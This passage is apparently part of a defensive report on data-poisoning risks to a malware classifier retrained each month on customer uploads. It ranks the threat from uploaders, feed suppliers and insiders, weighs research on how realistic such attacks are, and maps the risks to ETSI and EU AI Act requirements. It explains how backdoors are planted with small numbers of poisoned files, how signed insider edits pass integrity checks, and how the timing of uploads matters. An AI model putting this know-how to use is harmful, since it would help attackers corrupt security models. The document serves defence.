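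| Question | Uploader | Feed supplier | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can they write? | New files and their descriptions | New files and their labels | Stored files, labels, test files, software and alarm limits |
| For how long? | As long as they can open accounts | Until the contract ends | Until the company removes their access |
| How often? | Any day, within the limit per account | Any day, in large batches | Any day, though once may be enough |
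| How visibly? | A few files among thousands | Large changes show when staff compare sources, small ones may not | Secret edits fail the hash check, but signed changes look like routine work |
| Delay before effect? | Two to six weeks | Two to six weeks | The same for labels, none for alarm limits |
| How far back can the company recover? | 24 months, if it can link the accounts | 24 months, at the cost of 30% of its new files | To the last copy the insider could not change |

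The hash check protects mainly against people who are not allowed to change the data. An engineer who is allowed to correct labels can sign a false correction, and the signature will be valid. An outsider who has stolen that engineer's password can do the same, so the insider column also covers some outsiders.

The uploader has the least access but is the hardest to exclude. The company can cancel a feed or revoke an employee's access, but it wants new customers, so a blocked uploader can come back with a new account.

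### Ranking the risks

To decide where to spend money first, the company can multiply three estimates for each risk:

expected extra misses = chance of an attack in a year × months it would last × extra malicious files passed per month

Suppose the company estimates a 30% chance of an uploader attack that would last four months and cause 40 extra missed files a month. Multiplying these gives an expected 48 extra missed files. For the feed supplier, it estimates a 5% chance, three months and 200 files a month, which gives 30. For the insider, it estimates a 2% chance, six months and 150 files a month, which gives 18.

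| Risk | Expected extra misses | Control | Review trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploader plants a backdoor | 48 | At most 20 training files per group of linked accounts in the 12-month window | New accounts supply more than 10% of a month's files |
| Feed supplier sends mislabelled malware | 30 | A trial version trained without the feed, compared with the new version on independently labelled files | The feed changes its owner, sources or labelling method |
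| Insider alters labels, test files or alarm limits | 18 | A second person's signature on every change | Someone gains new access rights, or a hash check fails |

The limit of 20 files is based on Yang and colleagues' experiment, in which 100 poisoned files were enough for a backdoor. To submit 100 files, an attacker would need five groups of accounts that the company fails to link, which makes the attack harder but not impossible. The trial version without the feed requires one extra training run a month. It should expose mislabelled malware, but probably not a backdoor.

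A yearly review alone would miss changes in the answers. If the company shortens its release period from two weeks to two days, staff have 12 fewer days to notice an attack, even though no attacker has done anything new. The company should therefore also review the table whenever it changes the schedule, the training window or the way it labels files.

The ranking of the risks depends heavily on guesses. If the company raises its estimate for the insider from 2% to 6% to allow for stolen passwords, the expected misses go from 18 to 54 and the insider moves to the top. NIST doesn't set an acceptable level of risk because it thinks the right level depends too much on the organisation and the use.

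### Doubts about the attackers in research papers

Academic papers are a poor source for the probabilities in such a ranking. Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 415 documents, including 323 academic papers, for the UK government in *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI* (Queen's University Belfast, 2024), and considered the academic threat models unrealistic. A quarter of the papers assumed that the attacker could easily interfere with training, and 60% presented white-box attacks. The reviewers found no defence that anyone had evaluated in real-world use, and almost no company that had reported an attack on a deployed AI system.

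In many laboratory attacks, the attacker calculates a *gradient*, which shows how to change an input to shift the model's answer fastest. For *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), Giovanni Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson and colleagues worked with people from industry and universities and could not identify a real attacker who calculated gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

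*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based attacks are unlikely against software that detects network break-ins. Outsiders can't see the model's gradients, operators don't design these detectors for outsiders to query, and the features depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. According to the paper, attackers would find it more practical to make simple changes without any knowledge of the model.

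Only some of this applies to the malware company. Its attackers also have to keep their programs working, which limits the features they can change. But customers can query the classifier whenever they like by scanning a file.

Not finding attackers who compute gradients is also limited evidence that none exist. According to MITRE ATLAS, attackers can prepare some attacks offline, where defenders have little chance to interfere. The company receives only the finished file, which may not show how the attacker chose the changes. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues acknowledge that their public sources may not reflect how often attacks happen, and their search ended in 2023.

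An attacker has little reason to do difficult mathematics if an ordinary break-in works. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape when Developing and Deploying AI Systems* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) argues that ordinary computer attacks on the AI parts of a system are often more practical, provided the attacker can get in. Smith and Ingram work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, and draw partly on their own experience.

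Two examples involve software that AI developers download. In late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the main public index of Python software. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, and the standard installer gave priority to the copy on the public index. The package collected usernames, system settings and files from users' computers. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. These models exploited a file format that can run code when someone loads a model. Similar models were still turning up a year later.

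These attacks required no knowledge of how a model learns. At the malware company, a malicious package could give an outsider the same access as the insider. Smith and Ingram describe how an intruder could distort a model's answers by altering the step that rescales its input numbers. This might look like drift on the company's monitor.

Their comparison leaves out how hard it can be to break into a well-protected company. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that ordinary attacks are often more practical, and both papers on network detectors cite Apruzzese and colleagues for their doubts about gradients. These sources therefore shouldn't be counted as four independent findings.

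According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS added a maturity label in September 2025 to record how much evidence there is for each technique. "Feasible" means a technique has worked in research, and the other labels are "Demonstrated" and "Realized". Acquiring public models, datasets and software to prepare an attack, for example, is labelled "Realized". A company can use these labels to adjust its estimates, but they only show whether a technique has worked and don't measure how often attackers use it.

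### Why continuous collection makes some attacks cheap

It is implausible to assume that an attacker can interfere with training if a company trains its model once on private data. But if the company retrains the model every month on its customers' uploads, anyone with an account can interfere. So although Martinez del Rincon and colleagues criticise this assumption in a quarter of the papers, it is realistic for some deployed systems, at least with regard to access.

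Attacks on training data can also be simple. The spammers who targeted Gmail pressed a button, and the person behind the false ransomware reports submitted many variants of one program. According to NIST, the first known poisoning attacks targeted security software. One in 2006 misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Another in 2008 used spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it would block legitimate mail too. The researchers assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the filter, but sending such messages takes little skill.

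Smith and Ingram also say attackers can exploit drift. As the data moves away from what the model learned, an attacker can add inputs tailored to the new conditions and make the model less accurate. They call this poisoning in real time and say operators need to monitor the incoming data continuously.

An attacker who can easily add files to the data will not necessarily find it easy to poison the model. The experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Dolejš and colleagues made poisoning easier than it would be for a real uploader, who has to compete with thousands of genuine files and cannot choose the labels.

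The malware company can examine its pipeline to find out who can write to its training data. To estimate the damage, it has to run a test, such as planting 20 files containing a trigger among a normal month's data in an isolated copy of the system and then retraining that copy. If it still blocks malware with the trigger as well as before, the company can lower its estimate of 40 missed files a month, at least for that kind of trigger.

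The realism objection is most convincing as advice about what to do first. Requiring a second signature and keeping software up to date protect the company against both ordinary intruders and people who want to manipulate the model, whereas a defence against gradient attacks would not stop someone with a stolen password.

### What European rules require

Martinez del Rincon and colleagues found that most standards on AI security dealt with the design phase, and few with development, deployment or monitoring. The European standards body ETSI has since published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). This standard has 13 principles and covers a system's whole life, from design to disposal. ETSI adopted it in December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it.

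The standard defines threat modelling as part of design and development, but it requires organisations to repeat the process when they add or change a setting at any later stage. They must also check and clean their data again when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. The standard only recommends ("should" rather than "shall") that they review the threat model regularly and be able to restore a "known good state".

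The standard also recommends treating a major update as a new version and testing its security again, but it does not define "major". Each monthly update replaces only a twelfth of the malware company's training window, but six updates replace half. The company should therefore judge whether an update is major by the total change since the last full security test.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is binding law but covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. If such a system keeps learning after its release, its provider must reduce the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a system that ranks job applicants may learn from recruiters' decisions. If recruiters never interview the people it ranks low, it gets no evidence that it was wrong about them. Article 15 also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect,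 respond to and resolve attacks such as data poisoning.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and the second to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The malware classifier is probably not high-risk, because the Act's preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

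The table compares both texts with the six questions.

| Question | ETSI EN 304 223 | AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Where can attackers write? | Requires an inventory of assets and control of access to data and pipelines | Names training data, pre-trained components and inputs |
| For how long? | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |
| How often? | Requires protection against attacks through a public interface, for example by limiting the rate of access | No specific requirement |
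| How visibly? | Requires logs and recommends watching for sudden and gradual changes | Requires measures to detect attacks, where appropriate |
| Delay before effect? | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |
| How far back can the operator recover? | Recommends a restorable good state but sets no period | Mentions backup plans as an option but sets no period |

An operator could satisfy both texts without knowing how long a poisoned file stays in training or whether any saved data predates an attack. Neither specifically addresses poisoned files that reach both the training data and the fresh test data. ETSI requires test data to be protected against unauthorised access, but an uploader whose files the company collects for testing doesn't need unauthorised access.

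Article 15 also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". This phrase clearly covers intruders, but less clearly covers customers who are allowed to upload files, contracted suppliers or employees, any of whom could poison the data.

ETSI requires operators to tell users before they update a model and to explain whether they use customers' data for retraining. This helps honest customers, but it may also help a malware author who has an account. The company can announce the release date and still keep the cutoff for training data secret, choosing it at random within the two weeks before training. The malware author then cannot reliably time uploads for the last day, and some files meant for this month's update will miss the cutoff and wait for the next one.
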